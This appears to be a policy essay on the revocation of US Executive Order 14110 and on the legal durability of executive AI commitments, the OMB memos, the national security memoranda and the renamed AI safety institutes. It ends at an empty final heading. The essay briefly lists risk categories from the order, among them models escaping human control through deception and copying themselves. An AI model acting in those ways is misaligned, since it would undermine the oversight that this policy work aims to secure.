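# The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the durability of executive commitments on AI

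## What Executive Order 14110 did, and the legal tools it used

Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial ...", was the centre of US policy on AI safety for 448 days. President Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, by listing it in section 2(ggg) of a new order, according to the legal database CounselStack. A second Trump order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on January 31, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

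Many plans for managing advanced AI assume that governments will keep doing certain things for years, such as collecting reports on the largest training runs or funding a testing institute. These plans depend on the durability of commitments that the next government, or the same one, may be able to withdraw. Durability here means how likely it is that a commitment stays in force, and that officials carry it out, over a stated period. It depends a good deal on legal form, and Biden's order combined several legal forms.

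### What an executive order is

An executive order is a numbered written directive from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but nobody seriously disputes that the power exists. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide from Congress's research service, traces their legal force to two sources. One is the Constitution, which puts the president in charge of the executive branch, the armed forces and most foreign relations. The other is a statute in which Congress has delegated some power to the president. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

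Issuing an executive order requires very little procedure. The White House budget office and the Justice Department customarily review a draft, but presidents have skipped this step without legal consequence. Orders do not require the public notice and comment that precede most regulations. An order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, a president changes or revokes it, or Congress overrides it. Congress can override an order that rests on power it delegated to the president.

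The standard test for how far a president may go comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War President Harry Truman, facing a steelworkers' strike, ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional, since neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Justice Robert Jackson agreed and wrote a separate opinion, which has since become more influential than the majority's. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

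- Congress has authorised the act, openly or by implication. The president is at full strength here, with the powers of both branches combined.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only the powers of the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result tends to turn on circumstances.
- The act runs against the will of Congress. The president is at the weakest and can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

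Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways to take over plants and Truman had not used them.

Biden's lawyers evidently drafted the order with this scheme in mind. They cited a statute wherever the order placed duties on private companies, but could rely on the president's authority over federal agencies for provisions that addressed only those agencies.

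### Reports from AI developers

The order's most direct demands on AI companies were in section 4.2(a). *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, worked across many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse.

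Such companies had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, along with any steps the company had taken in response.

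Until the government published testing guidance, the last item had to include any tests the company had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Under a separate requirement, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

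The definition of a dual-use model is hard to apply before the model has been trained, so the order also set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Secretary of Commerce was to write and update the technical criteria. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The order covered a computing cluster if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that peak, a cluster would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes and the general threshold in about 11.6 days. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks to reach the general threshold.

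*Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) cites researchers who estimated that no model had yet crossed the general threshold and that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just short. So the rule was aimed at the next generation of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Section 4.2(a) only required companies to inform the government. It did not require them to seek approval, meet a safety standard or stop a training run.

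Biden cited as his authority the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry and demand information for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president's main powers under the act are to make firms put government contracts first and to expand the supply of critical goods through loans, purchases and subsidies. Biden used neither power on AI developers and only required them to provide information.

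It was debatable whether the act authorized these reporting requirements. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, published a paper criticizing the use of what it called a "Cold War–era law". The order's wording also suggests that the act was an awkward fit. It says the reports are meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which recasts a worry about dangerous products as a worry about supply. But presidents had already read "national defense" broadly. In April 2020, as Richards recounts, Trump invoked the same act to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and asking for reports is a milder step. If the act covers such reports, then under Jackson's scheme the president was acting with Congress's authority and his power was at its greatest. If it does not, it is hard to see what else would have let the Commerce Department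 compel a private company to hand them over. No court settled the question before the order was revoked.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Congress then moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026. Presidents still find the act useful, and *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported a new use that October. Even if Trump had left Biden's order in place, the reporting duty would have rested on a law that Congress has to keep renewing.

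### Customer checks by cloud providers

Developers can rent computing power from cloud companies instead of owning a cluster. Sections 4.2(c) to (e) dealt with foreign customers who might use American cloud services to train a model capable of malicious cyber activity. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US providers to report each such training run and the identity of the foreign person behind it. Providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers that failed to pass on the same information. Further regulations would require those resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities by recording names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses.

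The interim test was narrower than the one for developers. A model met it only if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with the speed and networking described above.

The legal basis for this part of the order was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order relied on an emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015, so Biden did not have to declare a new one. It also extended an identity-check scheme that Trump had ordered on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

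It also worked more slowly. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers, but only to propose regulations for cloud companies. Proposed regulations aren't binding, so cloud companies would not have to carry out the customer checks until the department completed the rulemaking.

### Tasks for agencies

Most of the order's text assigned tasks to federal agencies. Harris and Jaikaran count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, 27 of them in the part on safety and security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it. Much of that work went to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST. The Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear,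 biological or chemical threats. Other agencies were to report on openly published model weights, study the labelling of AI-generated content and speed up visas for AI specialists.

The president needed no special statute to tell officials to write a report, but his authority over agencies has limits, and the order reflected several of them. It excluded independent regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, from its definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to act. Agencies had to carry out the order within existing law and with whatever money Congress provided. Under Section 13, the order created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so an outside group could not use it to sue a department that missed a deadline.

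One provision used federal research funding to influence private companies. Biden directed the White House science office to write a framework for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Agencies that fund life-science research were then to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had no legal duty to screen, but those that declined risked losing their federally funded customers.

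Some tasks were also more exposed than others to a change of president. Many were one-off products due within a year, and a published guideline or report still exists whoever is in office. Other tasks recurred or had later deadlines. According to Harris and Jaikaran's April 2024 calendar, agencies were due to finish security reviews of their own data on January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation, and guidance on labelling official content was due that June.

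### The government's own use of AI

Section 10 covered how the federal government bought and used AI. It gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, 150 days to issue guidance, and the office issued it on the day of the deadline, March 28, 2024. Under the order, each agency was to appoint a chief AI officer. Agencies were also to follow minimum practices when a use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These could include checking data quality, testing for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use, monitoring the system after deployment and letting a human reconsider adverse decisions. The guidance did not cover military and intelligence systems, which the order left to a national security memorandum.

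These rules had a firmer legal basis than most of the order. Congress had already legislated on federal use of AI in the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, and the Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance under both statutes as well as the order. For instance, the yearly inventory of how agencies use AI did not depend on the order, because it has a basis in the Advancing American AI Act.

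### Why Biden used an order

The AI laws Congress had passed by October 2023 concerned the government's own activities. In addition to the two just mentioned, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 organised federal research. None of the three required private developers to test their models or report on them. According to *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank CSIS, the administration relied on its existing executive authority because legislators could not agree on how to fill this gap. Biden acknowledged that the order had limits. Williams (2023), in *Summary*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, notes that when he announced it, he also called on Congress to pass a data privacy law.

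Biden probably used an executive order mainly because Congress was deadlocked, though an order was also faster, with reports from developers due to begin within three months. But he could use only the powers and money that Congress had already granted, so an order could not have created a licensing system for frontier models with its own budget and penalties.

Congress can also make an order last by writing its terms into law. Richards gives the example of sanctions on Russia, which began as executive orders but which a president can now lift only by following a procedure set by statute. Congress did not do this for the AI order's reporting duties.

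### The other instruments

A commitment on AI can take several forms, including an executive order. These forms differ most in their veto points, which are the bodies that must consent or the votes that must pass before a policy can change. The president can change an executive order with only a signature.

| Instrument | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum | A presidential directive on security matters, which the president alone issues and withdraws | Biden's memorandum on AI of October 2024 |
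| Agency rule | A binding regulation that a federal agency makes under a statute, usually after public notice and comment | What the cloud customer checks would have become |
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes, in force until it expires, a court strikes it down or the legislature changes it | The Defense Production Act |
| State law | A statute of one US state, which federal law can displace (pre-emption) | California's 2025 act on frontier AI |
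| EU regulation | A law of the European Union that applies directly in every member state | The EU AI Act |
| Treaty | An agreement that binds states under international law | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Political agreement | A promise between governments that international law does not make binding | The Bletchley Declaration on AI of November 2023 |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company that no law obliges it to keep | The safety pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 |

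## How the order was revoked and what happened to each part of it

Trump had promised to undo Biden's order well before the election. The Republican Party's July 2024 platform called it dangerous and a hindrance to innovation, and pledged to repeal it. Once in office, Trump repealed it with one line in a longer list of revocations. Dealing with what officials had already done under the order took much longer, and a major part of that work, a national security memorandum on AI, stayed in force until June 2026.

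### One line in a list of 78

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, and later sent the text to Congress. The text, which appears in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists 78 of Biden's actions: 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. Order 14110 is the 59th item, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one imposing sanctions over unrest in the West Bank.

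Trump gave no reason specific to AI. In the opening section of the revoking order, he criticised diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and the order mentions AI only in the title of Executive Order 14110. The only immediate task it gave agency heads was to end diversity, equity and inclusion policies that Trump called unlawful and radical. They got no instructions about, for example, the reports that AI developers were supposed to send to the Commerce Department.

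Trump ordered two reviews. In section 3(b), he told his directors of domestic and economic policy to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked actions and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. They also had 45 days, until March 6, to propose more of Biden's orders for revocation. In section 3(c), he gave the National Security Advisor the same 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. Biden had called for a memorandum on AI in Order 14110, but he issued it as a separate directive, so revoking the order did not revoke the memorandum.

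### The review of AI policies

Revoking an executive order ends its instructions to officials but doesn't erase the documents they produced under it. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (Brookings, 2025) notes that the repeal nullified Biden's order without settling what would happen to the actions agencies had taken under it. Trump addressed those actions three days later in Executive Order 14179.

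Section 5(a) of that order, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), works in steps:

1. Three White House officials (the science adviser, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor) immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Order 14110.
2. They identify any that conflict with the new policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", or that might stand in its way.
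3. Agency heads suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. If an agency can't finish this right away, it grants every exemption that the existing rules permit in the meantime.

How quickly an agency can complete the third step depends on the legal form of what it wants to undo. An official can replace an internal memo in a day, but withdrawing a final regulation usually takes another round of public notice and comment. Under the fourth step, an agency could avoid that delay by exempting companies from a rule that was still formally in force.

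Order 14179 refers to Biden's Order 14110 as already revoked, and none of its own operative sections revokes anything. People often credit it with the revocation, probably because Trump wrote in its first section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies".

Trump set no deadline for the review and did not require officials to publish its findings, which made the fate of smaller items hard to follow. For example, Biden's order had led to easier immigration routes for AI specialists, and the American Immigration Lawyers Association found it unclear whether the new order would undo policies on several visa categories and on temporary entry for entrepreneurs.

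Section 5(b) did set a deadline for two Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memos on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB had 60 days, until March 24, to revise them.

### The emergency that stayed in effect

On March 17, 2025, Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a three-sentence letter. He wrote that Obama's national emergency over cyberattacks, the legal basis for cloud providers' customer checks, "remains in effect".

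When Trump revoked the order, the Commerce Department lost Biden's instruction to write rules on foreign customers who train powerful models, but the president kept the legal power to require such rules. Trump's January 2021 order on verifying customers' identities also remained in force, since the list of 78 revoked actions contained only Biden's. In January 2024 the department had proposed a rule based on both orders, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. A president could restore the instruction without declaring a new emergency, as long as presidents keep renewing the existing one each year.

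The position was similar for the reports from AI developers. The revocation removed the order that applied the Defense Production Act to AI developers but left the statute unchanged.

### Where each part ended up

The table shows what happened to the main parts of the order, and to two more orders on AI and cybersecurity that Biden signed in his last week in office.

| Component | Legal form | Fate | Date |
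|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters | Duty in Order 14110, based on the Defense Production Act | Ended with the order; a Commerce Department rule to make the reports routine was still only a proposal | January 20, 2025 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Instruction in Order 14110 to propose rules under emergency powers | The instruction ended with the order; the emergency stayed in effect | January 20, 2025 |
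| Finished reports and NIST guidance | Published documents, mostly without binding force | Neither January order withdrew them, though Order 14179 opened them to review | Mostly published in 2024 |
| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | OMB memo, based on two statutes and Order 14110 | M-25-21 rescinded and replaced it | April 3, 2025 |
| M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | OMB memo | M-25-22 rescinded and replaced it | April 3, 2025 |
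| Chief AI officers | Posts under Order 14110 and M-24-10 | M-25-21 kept them | April 3, 2025 |
| Order 14141, on AI infrastructure | Executive order of January 14, 2025 | Trump left it off the list of 78 and revoked it in Order 14318 | July 23, 2025 |
| Order 14144, on cybersecurity | Executive order of January 16, 2025 | Trump left it off the list of 78 and amended it in Order 14306 | June 6, 2025 |
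| National Security Memorandum 25 | National security memorandum of October 2024 | NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced it | June 5, 2026 |

The new administration probably left the two late orders off the list because it shared some of their aims. An oversight is less likely, since 17 of the 78 items dated from January 2025, including Order 14143, whose number falls between theirs. In Order 14141 Biden had offered federal land for AI data centres, with conditions on clean power. Trump revoked it six months later in an order that also promoted data centres on federal land, but without those conditions. He amended the cybersecurity order by cutting provisions he disliked, such as those on digital identity documents, and kept much of the rest.

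Some of Biden's other AI measures were agency rules that did not depend on Order 14110, so revoking the order did not affect them. One was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited exports of advanced chips.

### The budget office's memos

Biden's memo on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, is no longer in force, though some guides to federal policy still describe it as binding. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), numbered M-25-21, states on its first page that it "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the older memo as defunct. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced Biden's memo on purchasing AI in the same way.

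OMB replaced the Biden memos ten days after its deadline. They had stayed formally in force for 73 days after Trump revoked the order behind them, because nobody had rescinded them and M-24-10 also rested on two statutes.

The replacement memos were surprisingly similar to the originals. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the old and new memos on agencies' use of AI and found that OMB had kept much of the original wording but cut the length by about a third, from roughly 14,700 words to 9,700. The main provisions compare as follows.

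| Provision | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | Two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One category, "high-impact", with largely the same coverage |
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Required |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Required | Required |
| Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training | Required | Required |
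| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| A use that falls short of the minimum practices | The agency must stop it | The agency must stop it |
| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out of AI decisions | Required | Dropped, except in pilot projects where possible |
| Discrimination | Covered unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and loss of equity | Covers unlawful discrimination |
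| Uses presumed to need safeguards | Included election systems and many uses in education | Leaves these out |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

OMB still presumes a long list of uses to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, predictions of crime, decisions on asylum and public benefits, and the hiring and firing of federal staff. An agency that thinks a listed use is harmless must put its reasons in writing. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

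OMB mostly cut protections that individuals could have used themselves. A person who never learns that an algorithm contributed to a decision is unlikely to appeal it, so dropping the notice requirement also weakens the right of appeal, which OMB kept.

The change on discrimination is harder to interpret. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that OMB may have deleted some phrases only because they were redundant. But the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear, and agencies now have to apply "appropriate mitigations", which leaves officials a lot of discretion. Agencies must still look for unlawful discrimination, but this duty now covers less, because Trump declared in a separate order that the government would no longer recognise disparate impact. Most claims of algorithmic bias depend on this legal theory, which holds that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate through its effects.

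The memo kept more of the earlier guidance than the revocation of Order 14110 would suggest, partly because Congress had required OMB to issue guidance. Trump's staff could rewrite it, but they could not lawfully leave agencies with none. OMB states in a footnote that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum", and it cites the same act for a requirement that agencies publish compliance plans every two years until 2036.

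Another reason is that some of these policies were originally Trump's. In December 2020 he signed Executive Order 13960, which set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI and started the inventories. Biden never revoked it, and in 2022 Congress told OMB to take the order's principles into account. Friedler and Selbst also point to two senior officials in the White House science office, Michael Kratsios and Lynne Parker, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's first term; Parker had also served under Biden. But Friedler and Selbst put more weight on a structural explanation, that a government with thousands of AI systems needs a document of this kind to function.

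Friedler helped write the Biden memo and an earlier White House blueprint that fed into it, so she has some stake in finding that the memo lasted. But the texts support her and Selbst's finding, and Brookings reached much the same view. The White House had the opposite incentive, and announced in a fact sheet reproduced by the Benton Institute that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration".

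Chief AI officers show how both descriptions can be partly right. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings, and M-25-21 gave every agency 60 days to keep or name one. But the fact sheet, as quoted by the government technology publication MeriTalk, recasts them as "change agents and AI advocates". The post survived, with more emphasis on promoting AI and less on restraining it. OMB cites only two of Trump's executive orders as the basis for the post, so it appears to have no statute behind it, and a later president could probably abolish it.

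The purchasing memo changed even less. Brookings found that it kept most of the old principles, such as encouraging competition among suppliers. OMB added a stronger preference for American products, and vendors now need an agency's express permission before using its unpublished data to train the models they sell.

OMB's April 2025 memo gave agencies another year to adopt the minimum practices, which put the new deadline 16 months after Biden's. The old deadline had already passed when Trump took office, so agencies should by then have been complying or switching systems off. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the core requirements survived on paper but that "it remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented". The memo creates no rights for the public, so outsiders can do little if an agency ignores it.

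### The national security memorandum

National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25, covered the military and intelligence systems that the OMB memos leave out. Biden signed it on October 24, 2024. The National Security Advisor's recommendations on such memoranda were due by March 6, 2025, but Trump did not replace this one until June 5, 2026. It was in force for 88 days under Biden and 501 days under Trump.

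The long delay is weak evidence that agencies were still following the security memorandum. A president who dislikes an inherited directive can stop asking about it, and much of what happens under a national security memorandum is secret. But the delay suggests that revocation depends partly on what a new administration gets around to. Biden's AI order was a campaign target and lasted only a few hours into the new administration. The president could have ended the security memorandum just as easily, but it had been much less prominent in the campaign.

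The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25. In section 3(f), Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework that Biden's officials had issued alongside it. That framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions on launching nuclear weapons. Officials had 90 days, until September 3, to write a new governance policy. Trump thus withdrew the old safeguards before the new ones were due, whereas OMB had rescinded and replaced its memo on the same day.

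Trump told the officials writing that policy to keep it as consistent as they could with the rules for civilian agencies, and named M-25-21 as an example. OMB had based M-25-21 largely on Biden's M-24-10, so parts of the approach that Biden's staff designed for civilian agencies could also govern AI in national security.

Experts disagree about how much changed. The White House argued in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also saw a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that Trump had paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and told agencies little about how to protect them.

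Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, by contrast found "more continuity than change" once he looked past the rhetoric, in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations. Both Biden and Trump made human commanders responsible for how the armed forces use AI. Horowitz's main worry was whether the Trump administration would carry out its memo.

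Horowitz seems right about the general principles, but some specific changes are large. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, notes that Biden had relied on voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST, a civilian agency. Under NSPM-11, the security agencies develop their own testing methods. They must also ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, they must end its contracts. The memorandum followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

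Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. He approves of much of the memorandum, but the next president can rescind it in one sentence, as Trump did with NSM-25.

### Had the order already done its work?

Another commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the repeal had little effect because agencies had already completed most of what Biden had asked for. This is a reasonable argument. On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House reported that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule. Biden had set short deadlines, many within 270 days, so most of the work was done before the election.

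A later president cannot undo a task that is already finished. NIST published its guidance on managing the risks of generative AI in July 2024, and companies could keep using it whatever happened to the order. The same is true of the Commerce Department's report on openly published model weights. Trump's revocation also did not bind the states, several of which have since written the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations into their own laws.

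But published documents go out of date, especially in a fast-moving field. Biden had told the Commerce Department to keep updating the technical criteria for which models and clusters companies had to report. The order's revocation in January 2025 ended that requirement. It also ended the requirement to complete tasks with later deadlines, such as the guidance on labelling official content that was due in June 2025.

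The argument is weakest for the continuing duties. There were far fewer of them, so they barely register in a count of completed actions, but they included most of what the order required from private companies. How they fared depended on what other support they had:

- **Reports from developers and cluster owners** rested on the order's application of the Defense Production Act to AI. They had no separate rule to fall back on, and the duty ended the same day.
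- **Screening of synthetic DNA orders** depended on conditions that agencies attached to research grants. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days.
- **Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI** had two statutes behind them and came back in M-25-21, with cuts and a later deadline.
- **Public inventories of agencies' AI uses** had a basis in statute and in one of Trump's own orders, and carried on.

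The loss of the company reports probably matters most for managing advanced AI. For the order's first year or so, the reporting requirement applied to few, if any, finished models. That was changing as Biden left office. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations to train. The government gave up its right to the reports at about the time they would have started to cover the models it was most worried about.

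It is hard to say how much ending the reporting requirement reduced safety. The government did not publish the reports it received, so outsiders can't judge how detailed they were or whether officials acted on them. Companies could also keep sharing test results voluntarily, and some did so through the AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI. But after January 20, 2025, developers no longer had a duty under the order to tell the government about large training runs.

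## How the US and UK AI safety institutes were renamed and redirected

The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, because the Commerce Department had set it up in November 2023 using powers it already had. Companies therefore still had a government body to share test results with. Britain had launched its own AI Safety Institute the same week as the US.

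Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, Britain in February and the US in June. The US had a new president by then, but Britain had the same government before and after the change, so elections can't be the only reason such bodies get redirected.

### What the institutes do and what they rest on

Both institutes test frontier models, often before release, and develop better ways to measure what models can do. For example, testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a simulated computer network. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer.

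In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at hacking. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the gap is a rough guide to how long governments have to prepare after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model.

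Neither institute can license a model or block its release, and both rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. Neither has a statute of its own. The British institute is a directorate of the government's science department, and the American one is a unit of NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the American institute into law. Until a legislature acts, the minister or secretary in charge can rename either body or change its priorities with an announcement.

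The two institutes differ much more in funding. The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The Paris declaration

The UK renamed its institute on February 14, 2025, three days after an international AI summit in Paris ended. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the European Union, signed the summit's closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The US and the UK refused, although both had signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 months earlier. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris text was a political agreement. Its broad aims included safe and trustworthy AI, wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and less environmental harm.

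The two governments gave different reasons. British officials complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In a speech at the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and criticised the earlier focus on safety. The Trump administration also left its AI Safety Institute out of the summit (Axios, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025).

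The joint refusal is weaker evidence of a joint retreat from AI safety than it looks, because Britain said it objected partly because the text contained too little about serious risks. Still, two of the main sponsors of the Bletchley process had declined to sign its successor, and doing so required no legal step.

### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

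Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the science department would handle bias and discrimination. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and was told to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

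The letter still covered the dangers that AI models themselves could pose, a major concern for people who worry about advanced AI. A narrow reading of "security" would have left these dangers out. Kyle cited a warning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that danger could come from the models as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that the government must not ignore such risks.

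Accounts differ on how much the institute's remit had narrowed. In a statement to both Houses, Kyle claimed that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek called the change a significant departure, pointing out that the institute's stated goal at its launch was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. The launch announcement gave bias and misinformation as examples of such harms. Kyle and Hogarth may well have been right about how the team spent its time, but the government had promised a broader remit in 2023.

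The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the change on different grounds in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, focusing on the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, where the systems' cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. The government described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier AI, which is different from deploying it, though a body with close ties to the armed forces may find it harder to criticise how they use AI.

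Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute's old name for seven months, so the change of party doesn't explain the timing very well. Kyle presented the new name as part of a plan for economic growth and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. The new administration in Washington probably also influenced the decision. Kyle did not say so, but Trump's officials particularly disliked the subjects of bias and the policing of speech.

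### A promised law and a larger budget

Labour's 2024 manifesto had pledged binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the pledge in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

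By December 2026 the government had still not introduced the bill. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026), which doesn't commit the government to any particular law or date. Ministers also plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact. By repeatedly putting the bill off, the government avoided having to revoke its promise, and the institute stayed directly under ministers' control throughout.

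Yet the institute has done well without a statute. Narayan put its technical staff at over a hundred. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. That increase alone exceeds ten years of the American institute's current funding. The money was part of a package of over £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, which the Chancellor presented on October 28 (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

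The institute has now worked under three prime ministers from two parties: Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. This is decent evidence that a body can last for some years on political support alone. But all three wanted Britain to lead on AI safety or security, so the institute has not yet faced a prime minister hostile to its work.

### The American renaming

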